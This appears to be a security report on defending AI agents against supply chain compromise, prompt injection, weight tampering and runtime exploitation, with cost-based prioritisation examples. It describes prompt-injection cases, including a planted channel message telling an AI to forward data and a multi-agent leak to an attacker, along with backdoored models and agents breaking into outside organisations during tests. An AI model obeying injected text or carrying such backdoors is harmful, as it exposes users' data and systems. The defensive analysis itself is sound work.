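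Those comments show that people can read the list in different ways. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity secures AI agents, pointed out that expert opinion and incident records matched most clearly on excessive agency, and said companies should start there. Shankar Krishnan of PromptArmor pointed to new risks from connectors, skills and plug-ins. Rick Caccia of WitnessAI wanted clear guidance on runtime controls, among other things. All three may be right, but their comments are not independent readings of the data.

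Commercial interests don't affect every finding in the same way. ReversingLabs sells protection against supply chain attacks, yet it reported that supply chain risks had fallen from third place to fourth. IBM sells such a wide range of products that it gains little by favouring one attack route over another, but it does benefit when breaches look expensive and the kind of tools it sells look effective. Its claim that extensive use of AI and automation in security saves an average of $1.93 million per breach therefore needs more scrutiny than its ranking of attack types. Organisations that can afford a lot of automation probably differ from others in many ways that also make breaches cheaper.

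## How well each route can be defended

Incident records rarely include blocked attacks, so a better way to judge defences is to take publicly documented attacks and ask which controls would have stopped them. On that evidence, defenders can prevent most attacks through packages and the simpler attacks on running software. Limiting the damage from a prompt injection is easier than preventing the injection, and defenders have few ways to find a carefully hidden backdoor.

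### Fixed versions and waiting periods

A project that pins its dependencies doesn't receive a malicious release automatically. Pinning works better with checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anybody alters the file. The project keeps a lockfile listing the exact version and checksum of every package it uses, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match.

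Projects that referred to Trivy by a version label got the malicious code because the attackers could redirect the labels. GitHub also lets a project refer to a component by a checksum of its code, which the attackers couldn't have redirected.

Pinning a dependency doesn't help if the pinned version is malicious. In September 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of an npm package called dforge-mcp. It was the newest version for about 36 minutes, and anyone who updated a lockfile in that time would have pinned the malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports CloudSEK's advice to treat any lockfile that names this version as a sign of compromise.

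A waiting period reduces this risk by refusing any release younger than a few days. *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that William Woodruff examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked them. Ten cases are too few to give a precise rate. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and they exclude attacks that nobody has found.

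The option is now widely available. Willison notes that npm added it in February 2026. Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days by default, long enough to have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM and dforge-mcp. Researchers know less about how well it works in practice. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) examines who uses the setting but leaves its effectiveness to later studies.

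Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait rely on others to install the malware first and discover it. The LiteLLM attack supports him, since a researcher noticed it only because the malware overloaded a computer. If everybody had waited three days, that discovery might have come three days later. But some malware can be detected before anyone installs it. Datadog offers a free tool that scans packages before installation, although the company says such tools work only if they have rules for the signs a particular attacker leaves. The objection is a good reason to pay for more scanning, but a weak reason for a company whose agents hold valuable credentials to install new releases immediately.

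Delaying updates can also leave known flaws open for longer, so Dependabot proposes security fixes immediately. A company that delayed every update, including security fixes, would be safer from the LiteLLM attackers but more exposed to JADEPUFFER.

Another precaution is to stop packages from running code during installation, which npm is making the default in version 12. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* points out that this doesn't stop malicious code that runs when a program uses the package. The dforge-mcp malware, for example, started only when someone launched the MCP server.

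An inventory of components helps a company find out quickly whether it has a package that turns out to be malicious, though it doesn't block anything. Many people had LiteLLM because another tool had installed it, and an inventory would have listed it. Inventories are hard to keep up to date when agents install packages as they work. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) gives estimates from Bloom Security, based on data from dozens of organisations, that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. An inventory of a company's finished product would miss anything that an agent installed only to run a test.

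### What an attestation proves

Under npm's Trusted Publishing system, a maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository may publish a package and which workflow file (the instructions for the build pipeline) it must use. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. The project therefore has no permanent credential for an attacker to steal. The process also produces a provenance attestation, which records the repository, branch, workflow and exact version of the code used in the build.

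A build attestation proves that a package came from a particular build and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code wasn't malicious or that the person who started the build was authorized to do so. The TanStack attackers took over the project's real release process, so their malicious packages had valid attestations.

An attacker did much the same to Red Hat on 1 June 2026, affecting more than 30 npm packages. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that the attacker controlled a maintainer's GitHub account, probably through a stolen credential. GitHub's settings prevented the account from changing the project's main branch without review. So the attacker created temporary branches, some of which lasted about a second, and gave each one a workflow file with the expected name. npm checked the file's name but not the branch, and accepted the releases.

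The attestations correctly named the temporary branches, so anyone who had required builds to come from the main branch would have rejected the packages. Boost Security recommends this check, but it wouldn't have exposed the malicious dforge-mcp release, because that attacker could already change the main branch and edited the workflow there until it published automatically.

A safer arrangement requires a person to approve each release. npm has offered this as staged publishing since May 2026, and since September it has required a malware scan to finish before the maintainer can approve, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Boost Security thinks the approval step would have stopped the Red Hat attack, because the attacker's automated job couldn't have supplied the maintainer's second login factor. But maintainers have to opt in to staged publishing,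 and an attacker may be able to trick them. The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) describes an earlier attack in which a fake email got a maintainer to hand over both a password and a one-time code.

### The npm flaw of October 2026

Bloom Security found that an attacker could sometimes publish another person's package through Trusted Publishing without stealing anything. Suppose Anna tells npm to accept releases from the repository anna/parser, then changes her GitHub username. An attacker can then register the freed name "anna", create a repository called "parser", add a workflow file with the right name, and publish Anna's package.

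GitHub gives every repository a number that stays the same even if the owner renames the repository, and includes this number in the identity token. npm checked only the name. Bloom tested the whole attack on its own packages and repositories.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, but they were mostly obscure. Together they had just over a million downloads a month, roughly what LiteLLM gets in half a day. The flaw was also narrower than some coverage suggests. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that it affected only repositories that had never published a version of the package, because npm recorded the permanent number after the first successful release. Anna would have been exposed if she had set up Trusted Publishing and renamed her account before using it. A single hijacked package could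 still have started a worm if the right maintainer had installed it.

GitHub, which owns npm, received Bloom's report on 6 June and announced a fix on 2 October. A new Trusted Publishing arrangement now expires unless the project publishes with it within 48 hours. GitHub should probably have found the problem itself, because in April it had announced a change to fix a nearly identical flaw, which let the new owner of a recycled repository name get into the previous owner's cloud accounts (GitHub, 2026). Nobody knows whether attackers exploited the npm flaw. Bloom says that npm's arrangement with GitHub's rival GitLab has the same weakness.

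A package published this way would have had a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. Help Net Security advises users to check that an attestation names the repository they expect. But the attacker's repository had a name the project once used, so this check would have passed for a user who had copied the name from old documentation.

### Removing one of three abilities

No comparable check exists for text, because a stranger's email can be genuine, unaltered and still hostile. The newest models resist such text much better than older ones, but Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that users shouldn't depend on filters or on the model's judgement. A filter that catches 95% of attacks would be a failure by the standards of web security. He advises people never to give one agent all three of these things:

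- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send information out

To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs a system that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this combination, and says the vendors usually responded by blocking the system's means of sending data out. This is difficult because even an image address can carry data, as it did in EchoLeak. Vendors also can't protect people who combine tools from several makers, since each vendor controls only its own tool.

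The trifecta concerns theft. An injected instruction can also delete files or publish a corrupted package, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these by extending Willison's third item to include changing anything. The coding agent has all three abilities, and the company could meet Meta's limit of two in different ways:

- It could let the agent work only on bug reports from its own staff, so the agent never reads a stranger's text.
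- It could give the agent a copy of the public code on a machine with no credentials or private files.
- It could have a person approve every release and every message the agent sends.

The first option would remove most of the agent's usefulness, because strangers find many of the bugs. The second loses little, but somebody else has to publish the fix. Meta also allows an agent to switch during a session. For example, it can read the web first, then have its outside connections removed before it opens internal systems.

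Meta gives worked examples but no measurements of how well the rule works. One difficulty is knowing what an agent can reach. Cline's maintainers might reasonably have thought that their bug-report agent could not reach anything important, but it could affect every release through the shared cache. Another problem, which Meta acknowledges, is that people sometimes approve a warning without reading it.

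### CaMeL on a small task

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, lets an agent handle untrusted text without the text controlling what the agent does. A "privileged" language model plans the work without ever reading the untrusted text. That text goes to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a task like this one, in which a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in the company's general chat channel and tell him there is a meeting at 3pm.

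1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that reads the channel, gets Bob's address from the messages, and sends him the text.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the first line and stores the messages. The privileged model doesn't see them.
3. The interpreter passes the messages to the quarantined model and asks for Bob's address. The answer has to be in the form of an email address.
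4. The interpreter labels the address with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules.

Suppose an attacker posts a message telling any AI that reads the channel to forward the channel's entire contents to an outside address. The message might mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't forward anything, and the program has no step that would do so.

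The attacker could instead post a message giving a false address for Bob. The program would run as planned and send the meeting time to the attacker. The company could prevent this by allowing messages only to trusted addresses. But this rule would also block Bob's real address, because that came from the same channel. The user would then have to approve the address, or the company would have to keep a trusted address book.

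The guarantee therefore covers only some effects of prompt injection. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call it control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a step that the privileged model didn't write. This holds however persuasive the text is, whereas a cleverer attacker could change the success rates in the earlier table of model tests. The labels are less reliable. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a case in which a secret determines whether a line of the program runs. If the line doesn't run, CaMeL adds no label, and an observer could learn something about the secret from its absence.

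CaMeL also makes an agent somewhat less useful. Its designers, Debenedetti and colleagues, reported that an agent using it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84% for an agent without it. That is a small loss for an email assistant. The loss might be much larger for the coding agent, because the privileged model has to write its program before the bug report is read, and the right steps for fixing a bug usually depend on the report's contents. The company could let the agent plan again after reading the report, but then a stranger's text would influence the plan.

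Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. They asked one agent to get job applicants' details from a database through a second agent, then have a third send a summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents treated it as data, but the first then included the summary in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. The third agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

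Their solution is to pass untrusted data between agents separately from instructions. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with the new design. The 0.2% may make the older design look safer than it is, since an attacker who knew about the gap could target it every time. The new design completed fewer tasks, but only modestly fewer with the most capable models. The tests included no rules about who may receive which data, so the figures don't show how well such rules work.

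Nikolaou and colleagues have extended CaMeL with a check of the whole program before it starts. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL alone would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after hours of work. With the added check, the system rejects the plan immediately and returns it to the privileged model for correction. The check simplifies loops in the program, so it may reject some safe plans.

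CaMeL trusts the tool descriptions that the privileged model reads, so a malicious MCP server could still mislead that model. It also assumes that the privileged model is not compromised. If that model had a backdoor, it could write a harmful program itself, and only the interpreter's rules could block it.

### Signatures, training controls and tests

A company can protect a model file from tampering much as it protects a package. The publisher calculates a checksum of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from that publisher and nobody has changed it. If the coding agent's server checked the signature each time it loaded the model, it would probably detect replaced weights, unless the intruder could also change the program that does the checking.

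The signature should cover everything that comes with the weights. Arif and colleagues changed what a model's users saw by altering only the settings file and the wrapper, and a signature on the weights alone would have remained valid. Signing also doesn't help if the publisher is dishonest, or trained the model on poisoned data without noticing. JFrog's researchers, for example, could have put a valid signature on their credential-stealing model.

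To keep a backdoor out, the developer has to control who can change the training data and the weights, for example by requiring two people to approve each change. This hinders insiders and thieves with one stolen login. It protects less against poisoned web pages, because a developer that collects billions of pages can't check the motives of everyone who wrote them, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor. Customers can't confirm that the developer took any of these precautions.

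Customers can test a model's behaviour themselves. Running one as an agent with fake secrets would have caught JFrog's model, and changing the date would probably expose a backdoor like SilentCall's.

A tester's chance of finding other triggers depends on how often ordinary requests set them off. In the earlier experiments, between 0.1% and 0.3% of ordinary requests set off the word-combination triggers, so a tester would need roughly 1,000 to 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of setting one off. That is feasible, but no realistic number of tests would find a trigger of ten random letters. The specialised detectors that examine weights might do better.

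### Limits around the running system

Patching is the simplest runtime control and probably the most neglected. JADEPUFFER's operator exploited the Langflow flaw more than a year after a fix became available. Patching doesn't help with unreported flaws, or with a database that its owner deliberately connected to the internet.

Isolation means running the agent where it can't reach anything it doesn't need, such as in a container or on a temporary machine that the company deletes after each job. It limits the harm from both malicious packages and hijacked models, as long as the barrier holds. JADEPUFFER's agent got out of a badly configured container, and the Codex flaw let the model's output change the isolation boundary.

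A company can also restrict which outside services the agent may contact. This stopped JFrog's tampered model only when the restriction also covered the basic network service the model used, so a restriction with one gap may achieve very little.

Attacks that send data through approved services are harder to block. The EchoLeak researchers sent data out through Microsoft Teams. According to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), the worm could upload stolen data to GitHub if its first method failed. Blocking GitHub is difficult because coding agents normally need access to it. Blocking connections also doesn't stop malware that works offline. The Red Hat attacker planted files that contained the malicious program and ran when a programmer opened the project in an editor or in Claude Code. GitHub is testing a firewall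 for build pipelines, but so far it only records outgoing traffic.

Credentials should expire quickly and allow as little as possible, but narrow permissions are more useful against an automated attack. The TanStack attackers stole a short-lived credential and needed only minutes to use it. If it had allowed them only to propose a release, how long it lasted would hardly have mattered. Short-lived credentials are most useful against thieves who sell what they steal, because the credentials expire before the buyer can use them.

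### Comparing the controls

The ratings in the table are judgements based on the attacks described so far, not measurements. "Little" means a control would rarely change the outcome.

| Control | Supply chain compromise | Prompt injection | Weight tampering | Runtime exploitation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with checksums | Prevents most | Little | Stops a swapped file | Little | The pinned version may be malicious |
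| Waiting period | Prevents most | Little | Little | Little, and can delay fixes | Malware that nobody finds in time |
| Component inventory | Speeds recovery | Little | Speeds recovery | Helps find unpatched software | Packages that agents install as they work |
| Provenance attestations | Prevents some | Little | Little | Little | A hijacked build process |
| Rule of Two | Little | Limits damage | Limits damage | Little | Access that nobody noticed |
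| CaMeL | Little | Prevents added steps | Limits some damage | Little | False data, and tasks that can't be planned ahead |
| Signed model files | Stops altered copies | Little | Stops later changes | Stops an intruder's swap | A dishonest or deceived publisher |
| Controlled training | Little | Little | Prevents some | Little | Poisoned public data |
| Behavioural testing | Finds some bad models | Finds weak spots | Finds simple backdoors | Little | Secret triggers |
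| Patching | Little | Little | Little | Prevents most known attacks | Unreported flaws |
| Isolation | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Holes in the barrier |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Limits theft | Limits theft | Limits theft | Limits theft | Approved services that can carry data |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Misuse of what they allow |
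| Approval by a person | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Careless approval |

The last four controls help against every route, which is why advocates of the runtime view put them first.

To test this, suppose the company runs the coding agent on a temporary machine that can reach only the package registry and the project's GitHub page. The agent's credential lets it propose changes and reply to bug reports but not publish, and an engineer approves each release.

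The corrupted date-formatting package still runs, but the only credential it can steal has limited permissions. The model may still try to follow the hostile bug report's instruction to paste a private configuration file into its reply, but the file isn't on the machine. A stranger who finds the unprotected web page can start jobs and waste some money, but can't publish anything. In all three cases the company has reduced a serious breach to a minor one without detecting the attack or knowing how it began.

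These controls do almost nothing about the backdoored model that leaves out a security check. The model writes the code the company asked for and submits it in the normal way, without needing to steal a credential or contact anybody, so the engineer has to notice that something is missing from otherwise sound code. The controls do equally little about any harm that consists of a wrong answer, such as a false bank account number that an assistant repeats to an accountant.

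They also can't stop an attacker from misusing the permissions that remain. Suppose a shop's agent may give refunds of up to $50 without approval. An attacker who controls it can't empty the shop's bank account but can collect many $50 refunds. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says more generally that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised. CloudSEK made a similar point about the dforge-mcp attack, in which the maintainer's account had permission for every step.

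They also do not protect a company's customers from a supplier's mistakes. The engineer who approves the coding agent's releases helps everyone who installs the library, but LiteLLM's users could not have made its maintainers have an engineer approve releases.

Even so, it is mostly right to put these four controls first. Nearly all the harm documented in earlier sections was theft, destruction or malicious publishing, which these controls can limit, while harm from a backdoored model's wrong answers is still hypothetical. But anyone who acts on a model's output without checking it needs further controls. The refund problem needs a daily limit and an alert when refunds rise suddenly. For the missing security check, the company would need its own tests, written independently of the model, or a review by a second model from a different developer, which is unlikely to have the same backdoor.

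## How the right priority depends on the system being defended

An attack route's share of past incidents is a poor guide to where a defender should spend more money, because it leaves out what each attack costs and what it would cost to prevent. The share also depends on the defences companies already had. Old software flaws might cause few breaches because most companies install patches, so it would be a mistake for a company to stop patching because such breaches are rare. Figures from hundreds of organisations also average over very different systems.

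### A rule for choosing the next control

A better method starts with the controls that a company could buy and estimates how much loss each would prevent per dollar:

value per dollar = Σ (*a* × *s* × *L* × *f*) / *C*

Here *a* is the number of attempted attacks by one route in a year, *s* is the chance that an attack succeeds, *L* is the average loss when it does, and *f* is the fraction of that loss the control prevents. The sum covers all four routes because some controls help against several of them. *C* is the control's yearly cost.

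Suppose a software company (not the one in the first section) runs agents that answer customers' emails and help write the code for its products. All figures in this example are invented.

| Route | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | 20 | 5% | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Prompt injection | 10,000 | 0.5% | $4,000 | $200,000 |
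| Weight tampering | 1 | 1% | $4,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Runtime exploitation | 2,000 | 0.2% | $40,000 | $160,000 |

The company is considering three controls.

| Control | Yearly cost | Share of loss prevented | Loss prevented | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period for new packages | $30,000 | 60% of supply chain | $180,000 | $6.00 |
| Narrower permissions for agents | $60,000 | 30% of supply chain, 50% of prompt injection, 10% of weight tampering, 30% of runtime | $242,000 | $4.03 |
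| Prompt injection filter | $40,000 | 50% of prompt injection | $100,000 | $2.50 |

The company should start with the waiting period. The filter is the worst of the three purchases, even though prompt injection accounts for 50 of the company's roughly 55 successful attacks a year. The waiting period makes narrower permissions a little less valuable, because it leaves less supply chain loss to prevent. If the controls work independently, permissions would now save $188,000, or $3.13 per dollar spent. The filter would then save $1.25 per dollar and still be worth buying.

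Now suppose the company lets its email agent issue refunds, and the average loss from a successful prompt injection rises from $4,000 to $20,000 while everything else, including the number of attacks, stays the same. The filter now saves $12.50 per dollar spent, narrower permissions save $10.70 and the waiting period still saves $6.00, so the order has reversed. Permissions overtake the waiting period when the average loss passes about $8,700, and the filter saves the most once it passes about $11,400. The company therefore needs only a rough estimate of this loss, good enough to tell whether it is nearer $4,000 or $20,000.

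### A chat assistant without tools

A shop's website might have a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and returns. The chatbot can't search the web, open files or remember earlier conversations, so it reads only what the shop and the customer write. A stranger can't get instructions to it unless a customer pastes in the stranger's text. David C advises planning as if an attacker controlled the system's tools, but this system has none.

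Runtime exploitation is the first priority for this system. The things worth stealing are the stored conversations and the key for the model provider, and an attacker would reach them through ordinary flaws in the website. Smith and Ingram describe one flaw that is easy to overlook in a chatbot. If the website displays the model's output without checking it, a visitor's browser may run any code the output contains. This is called cross-site scripting, and web developers have long known how to prevent it.

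The priority changes once the chatbot searches anything that outsiders can add to, because prompt injection then becomes a serious concern. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a progression from simple chatbots to ones that search a company's data, and then to agents with tools and a memory. A memory can make the damage last. In one of the examples, planted text altered what Google's Gemini had stored in its long-term memory, and the assistant was still giving wrong answers weeks later.

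### A coding agent that can publish

The coding agent from the first section reads strangers' bug reports, installs packages and holds a credential for publishing the company's library. Defending it against supply chain compromise comes first, though not by much. The Shai-Hulud worms searched for this kind of credential, and a careful model does not protect against them. The evidence for prompt injection is weaker, because nobody has confirmed how the Cline attack began and the newest models resist most injected instructions. A lockfile and a waiting period cost a small company almost nothing, so they rank high under the rule even if the estimates are poor.

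If the company already has both, prompt injection probably comes first, because anyone can file as many bug reports as they like. It probably also comes first if the agent uses an older or weaker model.

Whichever comes first, the company should remove the agent's access to the publishing credential. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can comment on a bug report but can't publish a release, so an agent reading the stranger's comment shouldn't be able to publish one either.

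*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security agency (the Australian Signals Directorate) and agencies from four other countries, gives a hypothetical example of the same problem. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. Nobody notices for some time because the logs show a trusted agent doing its job.

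If the company with the coding agent counts only its own losses, and not those of the people who install its library, it will spend too little on protecting the credential.

### A company that hosts an open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. Suppose a law firm runs one on its own server so that clients' documents never leave the building. The firm might worry most about what is hidden in the download. It can remove much of that danger with little effort by getting the model from the original developer, in a format that can't run code, and checking that the file matches the published checksum. In separate guidance on AI supply chains, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) says safe formats rarely have significant downsides.

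Once the firm has done this, runtime exploitation is the top priority. The firm runs a server that a model provider would otherwise run, and confidential documents pass through it. Criminals already scan the internet for exposed AI services, whereas there is no well-documented case of a backdoor in a downloaded model harming the company that used it.

The firm also needs to be careful with the software that runs the model. Smith and Ingram describe an attack in late 2022 on people who used test releases of PyTorch, a library for building and running models. These releases needed a component called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own package index. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the public index PyPI, and Python's installer chose it over the real one by default. The malicious package collected usernames, environment variables (where programs often keep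 credentials) and files from users' home directories.

The model's source could change which threat matters most. If the firm chose a version that an anonymous person had fine-tuned for legal work, weight tampering would become the top priority, especially if the model could run commands. Testing would then be worth paying for, but the firm would have to test the version it would actually run. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite research in which the small errors from compression trigger a backdoor. The firm could test the original model, find nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by compressing it.

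### A frontier developer guarding its training process

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. Weight tampering is the top priority for their training process, even if it is very unlikely, because so many people use the models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a backdoor in a widely used model would cost its users $20 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so a control that halved the chance would be worth up to $10 million a year. If the true chance were one in 10,000, the control would still be worth up to $1 million a year.

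In practice, most of this money would go on blocking other routes to the weights. An attacker could steal an engineer's login, or corrupt software that the developer uses for training. Smith and Ingram mention errors in the build pipeline of TensorFlow, another popular machine learning library, that would have let an attacker create malicious releases. If a developer had trained a model with one of these releases, the attacker's code would have run inside its training system. This would count as a supply chain compromise if attacks were classified by how the attacker first got in, but the developer would still be trying to protect the weights.

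Evidence that anyone is attempting this is mixed. The Australian Signals Directorate's supply chain guidance says joint reporting has confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data and that several organisations have been victims, but doesn't name them. The *International AI Safety Report* is more cautious about whether tampering during development is feasible. Both could be right, because an attacker can poison some data without getting a working backdoor into the finished model.

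A reliable test for backdoors in finished models would let the developer catch tampering before release. The developer might then do more good by spending the money on containing its own agents instead, since agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into outside organisations during tests.

### What official bodies advise

Several government bodies have published relevant guidance since 2025, but none of the documents discussed here ranks the four routes.

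The guidance on agents is the most detailed. CISA (2026) wrote it with agencies including the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and announced it on 1 May. The agencies sort the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure (how agents and tools connect) and accountability. These groups do not match the four routes one to one. Compromised outside components, for example, appear under privileges, design and structure.

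The agencies come closest to setting a priority when they call privilege risks "a key concern" and say that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. This supports the runtime view's argument about permissions, but it doesn't show that attackers usually get in through runtime weaknesses. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out giving one a publishing credential. In a later statement, from July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists privilege escalation, prompt injection, data compromise and cascading failures without putting any first.

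The supply chain guidance, which the NSA and the UK centre also endorsed, tells organisations to base their priorities on their own risk assessments. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, grouped under headings such as "protect" and "recover". The draft's recommended priorities apply to the framework's subcategories, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. NIST does not assign priorities to attack routes. The agency is still reviewing comments on the draft, according to its *Cyber SI Profile* page ("SI" stands for "super intelligence").

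People could easily mistake OWASP's rankings for official ones. NIST's website hosts Sotiropoulos's slides, which include two of OWASP's numbered lists, but he was presenting OWASP's work, not NIST's advice. David C mentions that OWASP puts prompt injection first, but doesn't offer a ranking of his own.

The agencies have good reason not to rank the routes, because they are writing for organisations with very different systems. They also lack the data. In the guidance on agents, they acknowledge that threat intelligence is still developing and that current tests can miss critical problems. As a result, a small company gets more than 100 recommendations and little help in deciding which to follow first. The most useful one for that purpose is to classify each action an agent can take by its likelihood, potential impact and how easily someone could reverse it. This is similar to the rule above,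 but leaves out what each control costs and how well it works.

### Unknown numbers and attackers who adapt

Nobody knows most of the numbers the rule uses. A company can count its agents and price a filter, but it can only guess how many people will attack it next year, and that guess could easily be wrong by a factor of five. The table shows how two such errors would change the value per dollar of the software company's three controls.

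| Control | Original figures | Prompt injection losses five times higher | Supply chain attacks five times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | $6.00 | $6.00 | $1.20 |
| Narrower permissions | $4.03 | $10.70 | $2.83 |
| Prompt injection filter | $2.50 | $12.50 | $2.50 |

Each control comes first in one column, so a fixed ranking isn't very useful. But narrower permissions never come last, and their worst result is better than that of either alternative. A company that can't tell which column is most accurate has a good reason to start with them. It should probably add the waiting period as well, since that is worthwhile in every column.

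Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A company can partly escape the dilemma by starting with measures that are easy to undo. For example, it can switch off a waiting period in minutes, but it may be stuck with a filter it bought on a three-year contract.

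Attackers also adapt to defenses. Suppose an attacker expects to make $50,000 by corrupting a package that the company uses, $45,000 through an exposed server, or $10,000 by prompt injection. If the company blocks attacks through packages, the attacker switches to the server and is only $5,000 worse off. The company has to make both of the more profitable routes harder before the attacker loses much. Against this attacker, it gains nothing by working on prompt injection until the other two routes are worth less than $10,000. So the company should spread its effort over the routes that attackers would choose, rather than equally among all four.

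The rule overstates the value of a narrow control if it ignores losses that come back by other routes. If half the loss that the waiting period prevented came back this way, the control would save $90,000 instead of $180,000, or $3.00 per dollar spent. Narrower permissions would save more per dollar, unless much of the loss they prevented came back too. That is less likely, because they reduce the loss from every route.

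Attackers adapt. TeamPCP moved from attacking exposed servers to corrupting packages, apparently by choice. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that people trying to evade AI-based security filters often change their methods in response to new controls. A route can also become less important over time. David C says that SQL injection is now rare on websites because a decade of breaches led to better defaults. A company should therefore redo its estimates from time to time, and whenever it gives an agent a new tool or permission.

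But many attackers don't adapt much. A worm infects whatever it can reach, and a criminal who scans the internet for old Langflow servers will usually move on to another company's server rather than learn how to fool a model. A small company can therefore fix the weaknesses that are easiest to exploit and expect many attackers to go elsewhere, though this doesn't help the companies they attack next. A frontier developer can't count on that, because a foreign intelligence service that wants a backdoor in its model won't settle for another company's, and has the resources to try every route in turn. The developer has to protect all of them to a similar standard, including those that nobody has attacked yet.
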